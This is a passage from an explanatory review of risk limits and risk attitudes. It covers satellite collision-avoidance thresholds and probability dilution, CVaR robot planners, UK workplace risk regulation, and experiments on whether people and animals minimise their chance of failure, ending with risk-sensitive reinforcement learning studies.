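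The configuration matters because prospect theory does not always favour caution. Its value curve implies that people are more willing to gamble when facing moderate losses, so a designer who set the reference point too high could get a robot that takes more chances when it is running late. Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues later included a prospect-theory weighting among their options, but found a moderately pessimistic weighting most effective. They likened that weighting to the way people practise what they are bad at, but did not test this analogy on people.

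These simulations are not evidence about how people choose. The designers took the value curve and the probability weights from published work on human choice and built them into the agent, so any resemblance to people in its behaviour comes from the design. A good result shows that the rule is useful for a robot in a crowd, whether or not people cross crowds by the same rule. Tversky and Kahneman estimated their weights from gambles with stated odds, whereas a robot or a pedestrian has to learn the odds from experience.

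## Operating systems: risk limits in spacecraft, robots and industrial safety

Satellite operators apply limits on the probability of failure every day. The US military tracks objects in orbit and predicts which will pass close to a working satellite, and the satellite's operator then decides whether to move the satellite. A collision would usually end the mission, and the debris could destroy other satellites. In its handbook of best practices for avoiding collisions, NASA (2026) recommends a manoeuvre whenever the computed probability of collision is above 1 in 10,000.

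### How operators compute the probability of a collision

Operators know a satellite's future position only approximately, and they usually describe the error by a normal distribution. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) sets out the standard calculation of collision probability. The analyst subtracts one object's predicted position at closest approach from the other's and combines the two errors. Because the exact time of closest approach is uncertain, the analyst then drops the direction of relative motion and works in the plane perpendicular to it. Treating both objects as spheres, the analyst computes the probability that their centres pass within $R$, the sum of their radii, in this plane.

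Suppose the error has the same standard deviation $S$ in every direction in the plane, and the best estimate is that the objects will miss by a distance $D$. If the objects are small compared with the error, the probability is approximately

$$P \approx \frac{R^2}{2S^2}\, e^{-D^2/(2S^2)}.$$

The fraction is the area of the collision circle, $\pi R^2$, multiplied by the peak height of the normal distribution, $1/(2\pi S^2)$. The exponential lowers the result because the circle lies a distance $D$ from the peak. With a combined radius of 5 metres, an estimated miss of 200 metres and an error of 100 metres, the probability is about 1.7 in 10,000, so NASA would recommend a manoeuvre.

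### The threshold and the cost of a manoeuvre

NASA says operators have broadly converged on moving a satellite when the probability of a collision reaches 1 in 10,000, though a more cautious mission can choose 1 in 100,000. The manoeuvre should reduce the probability to about 3 in a million, because reducing it further barely lowers the satellite's lifetime risk. It also must not create a new close approach with a collision probability above the threshold.

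The risks of moving a satellite include stuck thrusters, other mechanical failures and a gap in scientific data until the satellite is back in its normal orbit (Hejduk, Snow and Newman, 2019, *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*). Moving earlier takes less fuel, because a small change of speed along the orbit shifts the satellite by roughly three times the speed change multiplied by the elapsed time. A push of 1 centimetre per second shifts it by about 2.6 kilometres after a day but only about 200 metres after two hours.

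An operator who waits therefore needs a larger manoeuvre, but may find that none is necessary. Hejduk and colleagues examined archived close approaches to twelve NASA satellites. Among those with poor tracking data, 59 were above the threshold three days beforehand, but only 33 were one day beforehand. NASA gives no formula for choosing when to act, and says that staffing and the disruption from a large manoeuvre often determine the decision.

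SpaceX (2026) reported to the US Federal Communications Commission that manoeuvres carry "considerable cost", without giving a sum. Its Starlink satellites still move when the probability of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, a threshold more than 300 times stricter than the usual one. They made 207,152 manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, about 1,140 a day. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* puts the total for the preceding six months at 148,696. These counts are a poor measure of how crowded space has become, because SpaceX has also changed its rule for when satellites move. De Selding made this point in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* about an earlier increase, which coincided with a lower threshold.

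A large constellation has good reason to be strict. If a fleet had 10,000 close approaches, each with a collision probability of 1 in 20,000, every one would be below NASA's threshold, but the chance of at least one collision would be about 39%. A limit on each close approach does not limit the risk over a mission, just as an hourly limit does not limit the risk over a day.

These thresholds could be fixed risk limits, but they could equally come from minimising expected loss. Suppose a collision has probability $P$ and would cause a loss $L$, and a manoeuvre causes a loss $c$ but removes nearly all of the risk. An operator who minimises expected loss will move the satellite when $P \times L > c$, or $P > c/L$. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 is right for this operator if a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a manoeuvre, while SpaceX's threshold implies a ratio of about 3.3 million. NASA's reasons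 sound more like a trade-off than a fixed limit. It defends its figure as a sustainable balance between safety and the effect on missions. It also suggests that an operator with more dangerous close approaches than it can avoid could accept ten times the usual probability for collisions that would produce little debris.

### When worse data lower the computed risk

As the error $S$ grows, the computed probability rises and then falls, a property of the formula called probability dilution. It falls because the same total probability spreads over a larger area, so less of it lies inside the collision circle. The probability peaks at $S = D/\sqrt{2}$. The table shows this for a combined radius of 5 metres and an estimated miss of 200 metres. Its last two columns show how often an operator would order a manoeuvre if the objects were in fact heading for a direct hit.

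| Standard deviation of the error | Computed probability, per million | Direct hits caught at 1 in 10,000 | Direct hits caught at 3 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 1.7 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 100 m | 169 | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 200 m | 190 | 68% | 99.9% |
| 500 m | 46 | 0 | 99.4% |
| 1,000 m | 12 | 0 | 97.6% |

The detection rates follow from the same formula. When two objects are on course for a direct hit, their true miss distance is zero, so the estimate $D$ consists entirely of tracking error. The quantity $e^{-D^2/(2S^2)}$ is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The computed probability stays below a threshold $T$ when this quantity is below $2TS^2/R^2$, so the operator fails to detect a fraction $2TS^2/R^2$ of direct hits. Once $S$ exceeds about 354 metres, an operator who uses a threshold of 1 in 10,000 detects none of them, because even an estimate that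 puts both objects at the same point would give a probability below the threshold.

Balch and colleagues reported similar figures for the collision probability of 4.4 in 10,000, which NASA analysts used at the time as the threshold for marking a close approach as high-risk. Analysts using it would have flagged 91.2% of direct hits when the error was ten times the two objects' combined radius, 64.8% at twenty times, and none above about 34 times. Errors of hundreds of metres are normal, and predictions made more than a week ahead can be wrong by kilometres.

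Balch and colleagues argue that the mistake is to treat ignorance as chance. If a satellite on a collision course fires a thruster in a random direction, a collision really does become less likely. Worse data doesn't move the satellite, but it can lower the computed probability of a collision, because probabilities must add up to 1 and any belief withheld from "collision" goes to "no collision". They call this false confidence, and prove that any method which expresses this kind of uncertainty as an ordinary continuous probability distribution will give high confidence to some false statement. They recommend drawing a region around each object's estimated position, large enough to contain the true position with a chosen probability, and moving the satellite if the regions overlap. This limits the share of collisions that the operator fails to foresee, whatever the quality of the data.

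One reply is that the low probability may be correct. As *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) points out, the standard calculation is the same as a Bayesian one that starts by treating every offset between the objects as equally likely. If offsets are spread that evenly, objects with vague tracking data seldom collide. Hejduk and colleagues compare them to two cars in a large car park, which are unlikely to be side by side. In the table's fourth row, 46 in a million such close approaches would end in a collision, so an operator who moved the satellite every time would make about 22,000 manoeuvres for each collision avoided. The detection rates are consistent with this because they describe only the rare cases in which a collision is coming.

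Hejduk and colleagues conclude that operators should treat a diluted probability like any other. In their view the default is to leave the satellite alone, and an operator needs positive evidence of danger to justify a manoeuvre. They counted how many manoeuvres the alternatives would require for the close approaches with poor data, at two days' notice:

- The ordinary probability called for 48.
- The highest probability that the formula could produce with a smaller error called for 95.
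- A rule based on overlapping regions, at 95% confidence, called for 364.

They add that about 95% of the debris large enough to destroy a satellite is too small to track, so operators already accept most of the danger. This argument is weaker than the one based on the number of manoeuvres, because being unable to avoid untracked debris does not justify ignoring debris that can be tracked.

Hejduk and Newman later conceded more of the problem in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, written with Hunter Morris. The three question whether offsets in orbit are as evenly spread as the method assumes. They also estimate that, for three satellites, the 1 in 10,000 threshold applied a day ahead would catch on average 71%, 39% and 70% of collisions with tracked objects. A test that presumes a collision until the data make one implausible could catch 99.99%, but preliminary work by NASA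 analysts suggests that it would require about eight times as many manoeuvres. NASA's current handbook still recommends the ordinary probability but allows operators to choose a more cautious method.

A low collision probability from poor data can therefore be a sensible reason not to move a satellite, but it is not evidence that the satellite is safe. If better tracking reduced the error from 500 to 200 metres and left the estimated miss distance at 200 metres, the probability would rise from 46 to 190 per million and NASA would recommend a manoeuvre. An operator who cared only about staying below the threshold might therefore prefer the vaguer data, much as the manager in Pozzi and colleagues' example might prefer not to inspect a damaged structure. NASA tells operators to check whether their data are good enough to act on. This prevents pointless manoeuvres but does not remove the incentive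 to prefer poor data, because an operator whose data fail the check does not manoeuvre either.

### A robot that plans with CVaR

*STEP* (Fan, Otsu and colleagues, 2021) describes a route planner for robots that drive or walk over rough ground such as rubble and caves. The robot builds a map as it goes and estimates how hard each patch is to cross and how uncertain that estimate is. It scores the danger by CVaR, then searches for a fast path that keeps the risk acceptable and stays within the limits on how the robot can move. The search uses model predictive control, in which a controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the start of the plan, then plans again with fresh measurements.

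Poor data make this kind of planner more cautious. Suppose the robot can cross a rough patch that it sees clearly, with a mean cost of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, or a patch in shadow, with a mean cost of 2 and a standard deviation of 3. The planner scores each patch by the average of its worst 10% of costs, which for a normal distribution is the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations. The rough patch scores about 4.8 and the shadowed one about 7.3, so the robot takes the rough patch, even though its average cost is higher. More uncertainty always raises this score, because it makes the worst outcomes worse. In the satellite calculation, however, the dangerous outcomes occupy a small circle, so a wider distribution can leave less probability inside it.

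Fan and colleagues tested the planner in simulation and on wheeled and legged robots that explored an abandoned subway and an underground lava tube. A later report, *STEP* (2023), covers the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, in which teams competed to search tunnels, caves and underground urban sites with robots. Real terrain is a harder test than simulation because the robot's own sensors produce the errors, and the planner has to work fast enough to steer a moving machine. The field runs show that a robot can navigate using CVaR in these conditions. They are weaker evidence that CVaR is the best rule, since a robot that crossed a lava tube safely might have done the same with a fixed penalty for rough ground. Competition results are even harder to interpret because they also depend on the robots' hardware, mapping and communications.

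### Limits on the risk of death at work

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, sets a limit on risk and also weighs the financial cost of reducing it. This approach began with nuclear power. In his 1986 report on the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk to workers and the public. HSE extended the framework to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

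HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, describes a framework that divides risks into three regions. HSE normally considers a risk unacceptable if it gives a worker more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year, or a member of the public more than 1 in 10,000. It considers a risk of death below 1 in a million per year broadly acceptable for both groups. Between these levels, a risk is tolerable only if the employer has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

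English law interprets "reasonably practicable" in a way that favours safety. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose 20 workers each face a 1 in 5,000 annual risk of death from a machine, and a guard that lasts ten years would halve that risk. The guard would prevent 20 × 10 × 1/10,000 = 0.02 deaths on average. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £40,000, and an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject a guard that costs £60,000. The employer would probably have to buy it under the gross disproportion test. If "gross" began at three times the benefit, the employer would have to pay up to £120,000. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets no single multiple, but expects a larger one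 when the risk is higher.

This arrangement avoids one fault of a pure risk limit, which is that it allows any increase in danger for any gain as long as the risk stays below the limit. Under HSE's rules, an employer below the limit must still keep reducing the risk until the next reduction costs too much. Above the limit, HSE normally does not accept cost as a reason to continue the activity.

The limit applies to each person, however, so an employer can meet it without saving any lives. If a job carries a 1 in 800 annual risk of death for the one worker who does it, splitting the hours between two workers brings each under the limit, at 1 in 1,600, but leaves the expected number of deaths unchanged. Such cases have to be handled under the duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls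 and colleagues object more broadly to how industry uses these targets.

NASA and HSE thus write down rules with the same form as the engineers' limits and prices, but this is weak evidence about how individuals decide. Layfield wanted public opinion to underlie the evaluation of risk, and most of the more than 150 responses to HSE's consultation were favourable, but people can approve a rule for a factory without following it in their own choices. A regulator may even write a limit down because people would not keep to it unaided. Even a sharp rise in satellite manoeuvres just above 1 in 10,000 could mean only that the teams follow the handbook, although *Conjunction Assessment Requirements for NASA Spacecraft* (Newman, 2026) notes that each mission's own team makes the final choice to manoeuvre.

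## Choice experiments: do people limit their chance of failing?

Experiments can show whether individuals try to limit their chance of failing, as institutions do when they set official thresholds. The most useful experiments have people choose between gambles that differ in the overall chance of losing money or missing a target, but in little else. If people care about that chance in itself, a small change in an outcome should have a large effect on their choices when it turns a loss into a gain.

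### Theories with a threshold

The economist Andrew Roy proposed in 1952 that investors put safety first. Zeisberger (2022), in *Do people care about loss probabilities?*, credits him as the first to suggest that people minimise the probability of failure. A safety-first investor fixes a disaster level $d$ and picks the investment that is least likely to end below it. If the return has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this probability is

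$$\mathbf{P}(R < d) = \Phi\left(\frac{d - \mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. With a disaster level of −3, an investment with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 4 fails 2.3% of the time. One with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 10 fails 13.6% of the time, so the investor picks the first. This is Geibel and Wysotzki's weighted rule at ξ = 0, where only the failure probability counts.

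Lola Lopes's 1987 theory is less extreme. As *Aspirations as reference points* summarises it, people judge a gamble by its security (the worst outcomes), its potential (the best outcomes), and how attractive it is relative to an aspiration level (a target they want to reach).

Diecidue and van de Ven (2008), in *Aspiration Level, Probability of Success and Failure, and Expected Utility*, add the chances of success and failure to an ordinary expected utility:

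$$V(X) = \sum_i p_i\, v(x_i) + B\,\mathbf{P}(\text{success}) - C\,\mathbf{P}(\text{failure}).$$

Here $v$ is the usual value of an outcome, $B$ is a bonus for reaching the aspiration level and $C$ is a penalty for missing it. Since every outcome receives either the bonus or the penalty, the formula is equivalent to expected utility with a utility curve that jumps by $B + C$ at the aspiration level. The model therefore penalizes failure, as the weighted rule does, but does not set a limit on its probability.

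The jump can make the same person avoid risk in one choice and seek it in another. Take someone with an aspiration level of 100 who otherwise cares only about the average payoff. They prefer a sure 110 to an even chance of 90 or 130, because the gamble falls short of 100 half the time. But they prefer an even chance of 80 or 100 to a sure 90, because only the gamble can reach 100.

### Moving one outcome across zero

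*It is Whether You Win or Lose* (Payne, 2005) started from a gamble that pays $100, $50, $0, −$25 or −$50, each with a 20% chance. In a study, 375 respondents could improve such a gamble by adding money to one of its outcomes. They responded most strongly to improvements that raised the overall chance of a gain or reduced the overall chance of a loss.

Whether explaining this result requires a jump at zero depends on the version of prospect theory. The table shows what each version predicts when someone adds $25 to one outcome, using the typical values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992. The original version, extended to five outcomes, gives equally likely outcomes the same weight, so its column omits that weight. Figures can be compared only within a column.

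| Improvement | Chance of gain | Chance of loss | Added value, original theory | Added value, cumulative theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 to $125 | 40% | 40% | 12.5 | 3.3 |
| $50 to $75 | 40% | 40% | 13.4 | 1.5 |
| $0 to $25 | 60% | 40% | 17.0 | 1.8 |
| −$25 to $0 | 40% | 20% | 38.2 | 5.1 |
| −$50 to −$25 | 40% | 40% | 32.1 | 8.3 |

In the original version of prospect theory, adding money to an outcome helps most near zero, because the value curve is steepest there. In the cumulative version, extreme outcomes get more weight than middle ones, so reducing the worst loss helps most. Payne found more support for the original version than for the cumulative one or for expected utility.

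In a second study, 151 people again tried to reduce the chance of a loss, even when this lowered the expected value. The original theory can produce this too, since with the same value curve a person would rather add $25 to the −$25 outcome than $29 to the −$50 outcome. Payne argued that theories of choice should include the overall chances of gain and loss, but his results also fit a steep curve with no jump.

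People might also count winning outcomes simply to save effort, since comparing two gambles with five outcomes each involves 20 numbers. *An overall probability of winning heuristic for complex risky decisions* (Venkatraman, Payne and Huettel, 2014) reports three studies in which people often chose the gamble with the highest overall chance of winning. Eye movements recorded before each decision helped to predict the choice. Use of this shortcut varied between people and situations, and Venkatraman and colleagues concluded that people switch among several strategies.

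Eye movements are limited evidence of how people compute a choice. In *Eye Movements in Risky Choice*, Stewart, Hermens and Matthews recorded where people looked while choosing between simple gambles. Gaze patterns hardly differed from one choice to another, but people looked more and more at the gamble they eventually chose. Gaze may therefore predict a choice because a preference is already forming, without showing what produced that preference.

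### The same lotteries with and without a difference in losses

Zeisberger used simpler lotteries, with four equally likely outcomes. In his first experiment, 141 students each made three choices between a lottery called LOW, for its low chance of a loss, and one called HIGH. They started with €50, and one in 20 played for real money. The two lotteries differed in their chance of a loss only in the first choice.

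| Task | LOW outcomes (€) | HIGH outcomes (€) | Chance of loss, LOW / HIGH | Mean, LOW / HIGH | Chose LOW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −45, 0.50, 1, 52 | −40, −1, −0.50, 56 | 25% / 75% | 2.13 / 3.63 | 68.8% |
| 2 | −45, −1, −0.50, 52 | −40, −6, −2, 56 | 75% / 75% | 1.38 / 2.00 | 41.8% |
| 3 | −45, 2, 6, 52 | −40, 0.50, 1, 56 | 25% / 25% | 3.75 / 4.38 | 51.1% |

In the first task, more than two-thirds of participants chose LOW, even though HIGH has a better mean, a slightly smaller spread and a higher score under cumulative prospect theory with its usual parameter values. The preference for LOW disappeared when both lotteries had the same chance of a loss. If people chose by the mean, LOW would have been least popular in the first task, where HIGH's advantage in the mean is largest.

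A preference for whichever lottery will probably pay more cannot explain the change either, because LOW beats HIGH with probability 9/16 in all three tasks if the lotteries are independent. A modest jump in utility at zero is enough to explain it. In the first task, LOW pays €1.50 less on average than HIGH but cuts the chance of a loss by 50 percentage points, so someone who otherwise cares only about the mean would choose LOW if avoiding a loss were worth more than €3.

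The best rival explanation is a value curve that flattens very quickly on both sides of zero, so that all losses feel almost equally bad and all gains almost equally good. Zeisberger writes that people with such a curve would choose LOW in all three tasks, but his figures give HIGH a slightly higher value in the third (−2.56 against −2.77). The second task is therefore the decisive one, because such a curve favours LOW there and most participants chose HIGH. Ordinary loss aversion does not help, because HIGH's largest loss is smaller than LOW's.

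The stakes were small for most participants, since 19 in 20 received no money from their choice. Zeisberger cites earlier work in which Haim and Moshe Levy found the same pattern with stakes of up to $1,500 and among fund managers and financial analysts.

### One round or twenty-five

In Zeisberger's repeated tasks, people seem to be cautious about each round rather than the whole series. He gave 74 students 20 Swiss francs and let them choose in each of 25 rounds how much of their money to invest. Half saw a LOW investment, which returned −13%, 0.5%, 1% or 13%, and half saw a HIGH one, which returned −8%, −1%, −0.5% or 16%. In the last ten rounds, the LOW group invested 67.8% of their money on average and the HIGH group 38.5%.

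Over all 25 rounds, HIGH is the safer investment. Working through the possible sequences shows that someone who invested everything in every round would finish with less than 20 francs about 24% of the time with HIGH and about 51% with LOW. Participants who wanted to limit their chance of finishing behind should therefore have invested more readily in HIGH. Those who avoided it were trying to escape frequent small losses along the way.

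Some of them may have misjudged the investments. A week later, Zeisberger asked what someone who invested everything would have on average after 25 rounds. The median answers were 24.5 francs for LOW and 23.0 for HIGH, but the correct figures are 22.0 and 29.9. People who believed LOW would earn more had an ordinary reason to invest in it. A small survey by Hersh Shefrin also supports this explanation. Of 25 business students, 80% chose LOW for a single round, but only 56% chose it for a series of 25.

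### A null result, and what people call risky

Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven (2015), in *No aspiration to win?*, tested directly for the jump in utility at zero. According to Zeisberger, they asked participants for certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that a person considers as good as each lottery. If utility jumps at zero, this amount should change abruptly when an outcome moves from just below zero to just above it. In two experiments, they found no support for an aspiration level at zero, whether the lotteries had few outcomes and round probabilities or were more complicated.

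The method might explain the conflict. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that people often choose the bet that is more likely to win but put a higher price on the one with the larger prize. People seem to focus more on amounts when asked for a price and more on probabilities when asked to choose. But Zeisberger's investors also stated amounts, and they still showed a large effect. Alternatively, people may have aspiration levels that are not always at zero. Either way, the null result makes it hard to defend a fixed jump at zero as a general feature of human preferences.

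People seem to use the chance of a loss when they judge how risky something is. Zeisberger cites a 2020 study by Felix Holzmeister and colleagues, and other work of his own, that link investors' perception of risk to the probability of loss when returns can take many values. Such judgements differ from choices, because a person can call an investment risky and still buy it. There is also some evidence from markets. *Aspiration Level, Probability of Success, and Stock Returns* reports that shares with a high probability of success have lower expected returns, even after controlling for common risk factors, as we would expect if investors paid extra for a good chance of success. However, market prices also depend on investors' beliefs about future returns, which researchers can control only in experiments.

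### When a hungry animal should gamble

A small bird in winter may die overnight if it has eaten less than a threshold amount by dusk. Under the energy-budget rule, which Thomas Caraco and David Stephens developed around 1980, an animal should prefer a steady food source when it expects to meet its needs and a variable one when it does not.

Roy's formula gives the same result. Suppose a bird needs 100 units of energy and can feed at a steady patch with a standard deviation of 5 or a variable one with a standard deviation of 20. If both patches yield 110 on average, the chance of starving is 2.3% at the steady patch and 31% at the variable one, so the bird should choose the steady patch to minimise that chance. If both yield 90, the chances are 97.7% and 69%, so it should choose the variable patch.

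*Predicting Risk-Sensitivity in Humans and Lower Animals* (Weber, Shafir and Blais, 2001) describes Sharoni Shafir's 2000 meta-analysis of 57 experiments. Wasps, bees, fish and songbirds learned about a constant food source and a variable one with the same average, then chose between them. Shafir compared their choices with the variable source's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. In the 49 experiments in which animals had enough food, they chose the constant source more often when the coefficient was higher. In the eight in which they were short of food, they chose it less often when the coefficient was higher. When the standard deviation equals the mean, the fitted lines put the share of constant choices at about 63% for well-fed animals and 40% for hungry ones.

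The change of direction supports the rule, but the evidence for that change is weak. The trend for hungry animals comes from only eight experiments and is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The rule also predicts that risk sensitivity depends on variance, but among bees and wasps feeding on nectar, the coefficient of variation accounted for 71% of the differences in risk sensitivity and the variance for about 1%. Weber and colleagues add that animals and people often depart from what variance-based models predict.

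Alex Kacelnik and collaborators have proposed that animals evaluate or remember amounts in proportion to their size, so that the difference between 1 and 2 seeds seems as large as the difference between 10 and 20. This could make a well-fed animal avoid variable food even if it had no threshold, but it would not by itself make the same animal seek variable food when hungry. The few experiments with hungry animals are therefore the most informative, and caution in well-fed animals is only weak evidence that they minimise their chance of starving.

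### People with a points target

Kolling, Wittmann and Rushworth (2014), in *Multiple Neural Mechanisms of Decision Making and Their Competition*, turned the animal's problem into a game. Each of 18 participants made a series of eight choices between a safer option and one that was less likely to succeed but worth more points. Participants kept the points from that series if they reached a target and lost them all if they fell short.

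One pair of options was a 90% chance of 120 points and a 30% chance of 210. The safer option is better on average, at 108 points against 63. If a participant has one choice left and needs 110 more points, it also gives the better chance of reaching the target. But if they need 150 more, only the riskier option can get them there, with a 30% chance.

Kolling and colleagues measured the pressure to take risks as the number of points still needed divided by the number of choices left. A participant who is 480 points short with three choices left needs 160 points per choice. Farhi's R2L method for machines tracks a similar quantity. Participants took the riskier option more often as this pressure rose (t(17) = 6.88), even after accounting for how attractive the two options were. They still leaned towards the safer option overall, and their choices matched those of a nearly optimal model more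 reliably when the model's choice was the safer option than when it was the riskier one.

Brain scans showed that activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, rose with the same pressure when people chose the safer option and fell with it when they chose the riskier one. This shows that the brain carries information related to the gap between the current total and the target, but not that it computes a failure probability, because pressure here is the average number of points needed per choice, which is a different quantity.

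The target in this game was part of the payment rule. Even a person who only wanted to maximise expected points would gamble when far behind, because points below the target were worthless. The experiment therefore shows that people can adapt to a threshold set by someone else, but not that they use their own thresholds in other choices.

Cuevas Rivera, Ott and colleagues (2018), in *Context-Dependent Risk Aversion*, repeated the game with 35 people, who each played 48 series. The average results were similar, but individuals differed greatly. For 25 of them, a statistical test found no significant evidence that pressure changed their willingness to take risks. Those 25 may still have taken the target into account, since the test grouped very different situations together and high pressure was rare.

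Cuevas Rivera and colleagues also fitted models of what each person was trying to achieve. One model used an S-shaped curve that could approximate a sharp threshold at the target. Another used an exponential curve, in which more points were always better and the target had no special value. The exponential model explained the choices better. It had one fewer adjustable number, which was an advantage in the comparison, and participants received a flat €10, so they had no financial reason to care about the target. Even so, the result is surprising because the game had an explicit threshold.

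### What prospect theory can already explain

Prospect theory, with the target as the reference point, may explain why people gamble when they are behind, because its value curve flattens as losses grow. The 204 human choices that Weber and colleagues collected from 18 studies fit this explanation. More variation in the outcomes made people choose the sure option more often when the outcomes were described as gains, and less often when they were described as losses. The description mattered more than whether people actually gained or lost money.

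Prospect theory and a threshold rule predict different choices when the target is out of reach. Suppose a person is 100 points short and can take either a sure 40 points or an even chance of 80 or nothing. Neither option reaches the target. If the value of a shortfall is minus twice its square root, the sure option is worth −15.5 and the gamble −14.5, so a person who follows prospect theory gambles. Someone who cares only about average points and reaching the target has no reason to prefer either. Gambling alone is therefore poor evidence that people or hungry animals use a threshold.

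Explaining Payne's results doesn't require a threshold either, if one uses the original version of prospect theory. Zeisberger's first experiment is harder to explain without a threshold. Cumulative prospect theory predicts the majority's choice in the first task only if its curvature is unusually strong, and it then predicts the wrong choice in the second task.

In other experiments the two theories are almost impossible to tell apart. *Effects of different feedback types on information integration in repeated monetary gambles* describes participants who largely ignored the amounts and chose the lottery with the higher chance of winning. A rule that always picks the likelier win fitted their choices well, but cumulative prospect theory fitted equally well with a rather flat value curve. As the curve flattens on each side of zero, the sizes of wins and losses matter less, until only the difference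 between winning and losing remains and prospect theory becomes a rule about the chance of failure.

Zeisberger's lotteries are the best evidence here that people care about the chance of a loss in itself, but they do not show that people set a limit on it. Each lottery had either a 25% or a 75% chance of a loss, so the majority's choice in the first task fits any limit between those two figures and a price of more than €3 on the chance of a loss equally well.

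## Learning experiments: risk attitudes that come from experience

Zeisberger's participants could read the outcomes and odds of each lottery before they chose. Outside the laboratory, people mostly have to try an option to find out what it leads to, and their attitudes to risk may then come from how they learn.

### How two learning rates change the value of a gamble

Suppose a person chooses repeatedly between two buttons. One always pays 20 cents, and the other pays 0 or 40 cents with equal probability. The person doesn't know this, so they keep a running estimate $V$ of what each button pays. They update it by Mihatsch and Neuneier's method, with a learning rate of $\eta^+$ when the payoff is above the estimate and $\eta^-$ when it is below. Suppose $\eta^+ = 0.1$, $\eta^- = 0.3$, and the estimate for the gamble starts at 20. A win raises it to 22, and a loss then cuts it to 15.4. Another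 win and another loss leave it at 12.5. The estimate falls because each of these losses moves it further than the win before it.

The estimate ends up fluctuating around the level where these moves balance:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^+ (40 - V) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^- V \quad\Rightarrow\quad V = \frac{40\,\eta^+}{\eta^+ + \eta^-}.$$

Equal learning rates for good and bad surprises give an estimate of 20 for the gamble, which is its true mean. A rate of 0.1 for good surprises and 0.3 for bad ones gives 10, and swapping the rates gives 30. The estimate for the sure button approaches 20 whatever the rates are, because its prediction errors shrink to zero. So a person who learns more from bad surprises avoids the gamble, while one who learns more from good surprises seeks it out.

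The learned value is $20(1 - \kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is Mihatsch and Neuneier's parameter and equals 0.5 for learning rates of 0.1 and 0.3. More generally, an even chance of $m + s$ or $m - s$ has a learned value of $m - \kappa s$. The deduction, $\kappa s$, grows with the standard deviation $s$ and does not depend on the mean $m$.

Mahajan and Seymour class this rule with objectives that penalise variance. The resemblance is close for even chances but fails for lopsided gambles. With learning rates of 0.1 and 0.3, the learner values the windfall policy for the rooftop tank at −10.7 and the even-odds policy at −12.5. It therefore prefers the windfall policy, even though that policy's standard deviation is nearly twice as large, and in this respect it is more like a planner who uses CVaR.

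### Sixteen people and five slot machines

Niv, Edlund and colleagues (2012) used this gamble in a brain-scan experiment, described in *Neural Prediction Errors Reveal a Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement-Learning Process in the Human Brain*. Sixteen participants played slot machines of different colours. One machine always paid 40 cents, one always paid 20, two paid nothing, and one paid 0 or 40 with equal probability. Participants had to learn the payoffs by playing. On some trials they chose between two machines, and on others they had to play the only one shown. On 30 of the 234 trials, they chose between the sure 20 cents and the gamble.

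Most participants preferred the sure 20 and a few preferred the gamble, though individuals also changed between sessions. Bad luck could not explain the caution, because every group of eight payoffs from the gamble contained exactly four wins. Niv and colleagues compared three models of how the preferences arose:

- In the ordinary model, both learning rates are the same. It can still produce caution, because a person whose estimate has fallen after a few losses plays the gamble less and has fewer chances to correct the error. It cannot produce a taste for risk.
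- In the utility model, 40 cents may feel like more or less than twice 20 cents.
- In the risk-sensitive model, good and bad surprises have different learning rates.

The extra parameter significantly improved the fit for 14 participants in the risk-sensitive model but for only six in the utility model. In a direct comparison, the risk-sensitive model fitted better for all but one person. The fitted difference between the two rates also correlated at 0.90 with how often a person chose the sure 20, but this is hardly a separate finding, since both numbers come from the same choices.

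The scans provided an independent check. When a machine first appears, the prediction error equals that machine's learned value, so Niv and colleagues used the signal in the nucleus accumbens to estimate how much each participant valued the sure 20 and the gamble. They used only the trials without a choice. The difference between the two estimates had a correlation of 0.60 with the participant's preference for the sure option. With 16 people, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.15 to 0.84, so the link is probably real but its strength is very uncertain.

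The utility model predicts that cautious people's response to sure payments should rise less from 20 to 40 cents than from 0 to 20. Niv and colleagues found no such relationship, though they accept that a null result is weak evidence. They also found no sign that the accumbens responded more strongly to bad outcomes than to good ones in cautious people. So the scans support the claim that people learn different values for the same gamble, but they do not show that people learn at different rates from good and bad outcomes.

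### A mutation that should change the learning rates

DYT1 dystonia, a rare movement disorder caused by a mutation in a single gene, gave researchers a way to test the mechanism. In rodents with the mutation, the connections from the cortex to the striatum, a deep brain region that includes the nucleus accumbens, strengthen too easily and weaken too little. If these connections store learned values, patients should learn too much from good surprises and too little from bad ones.

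Arkadir, Radulescu and colleagues (2016), in *DYT1 dystonia increases risk taking in humans*, gave 13 patients and 13 matched volunteers a smaller version of the slot-machine task, with a choice between a sure 5 cents and an even chance of 0 or 10 cents. The patients chose the gamble 44% of the time and the volunteers 25%. Patients with more severe symptoms tended to take more risks (a correlation of 0.62). The patients returned to the gamble more often after a win than after a loss, so they were not choosing at random.

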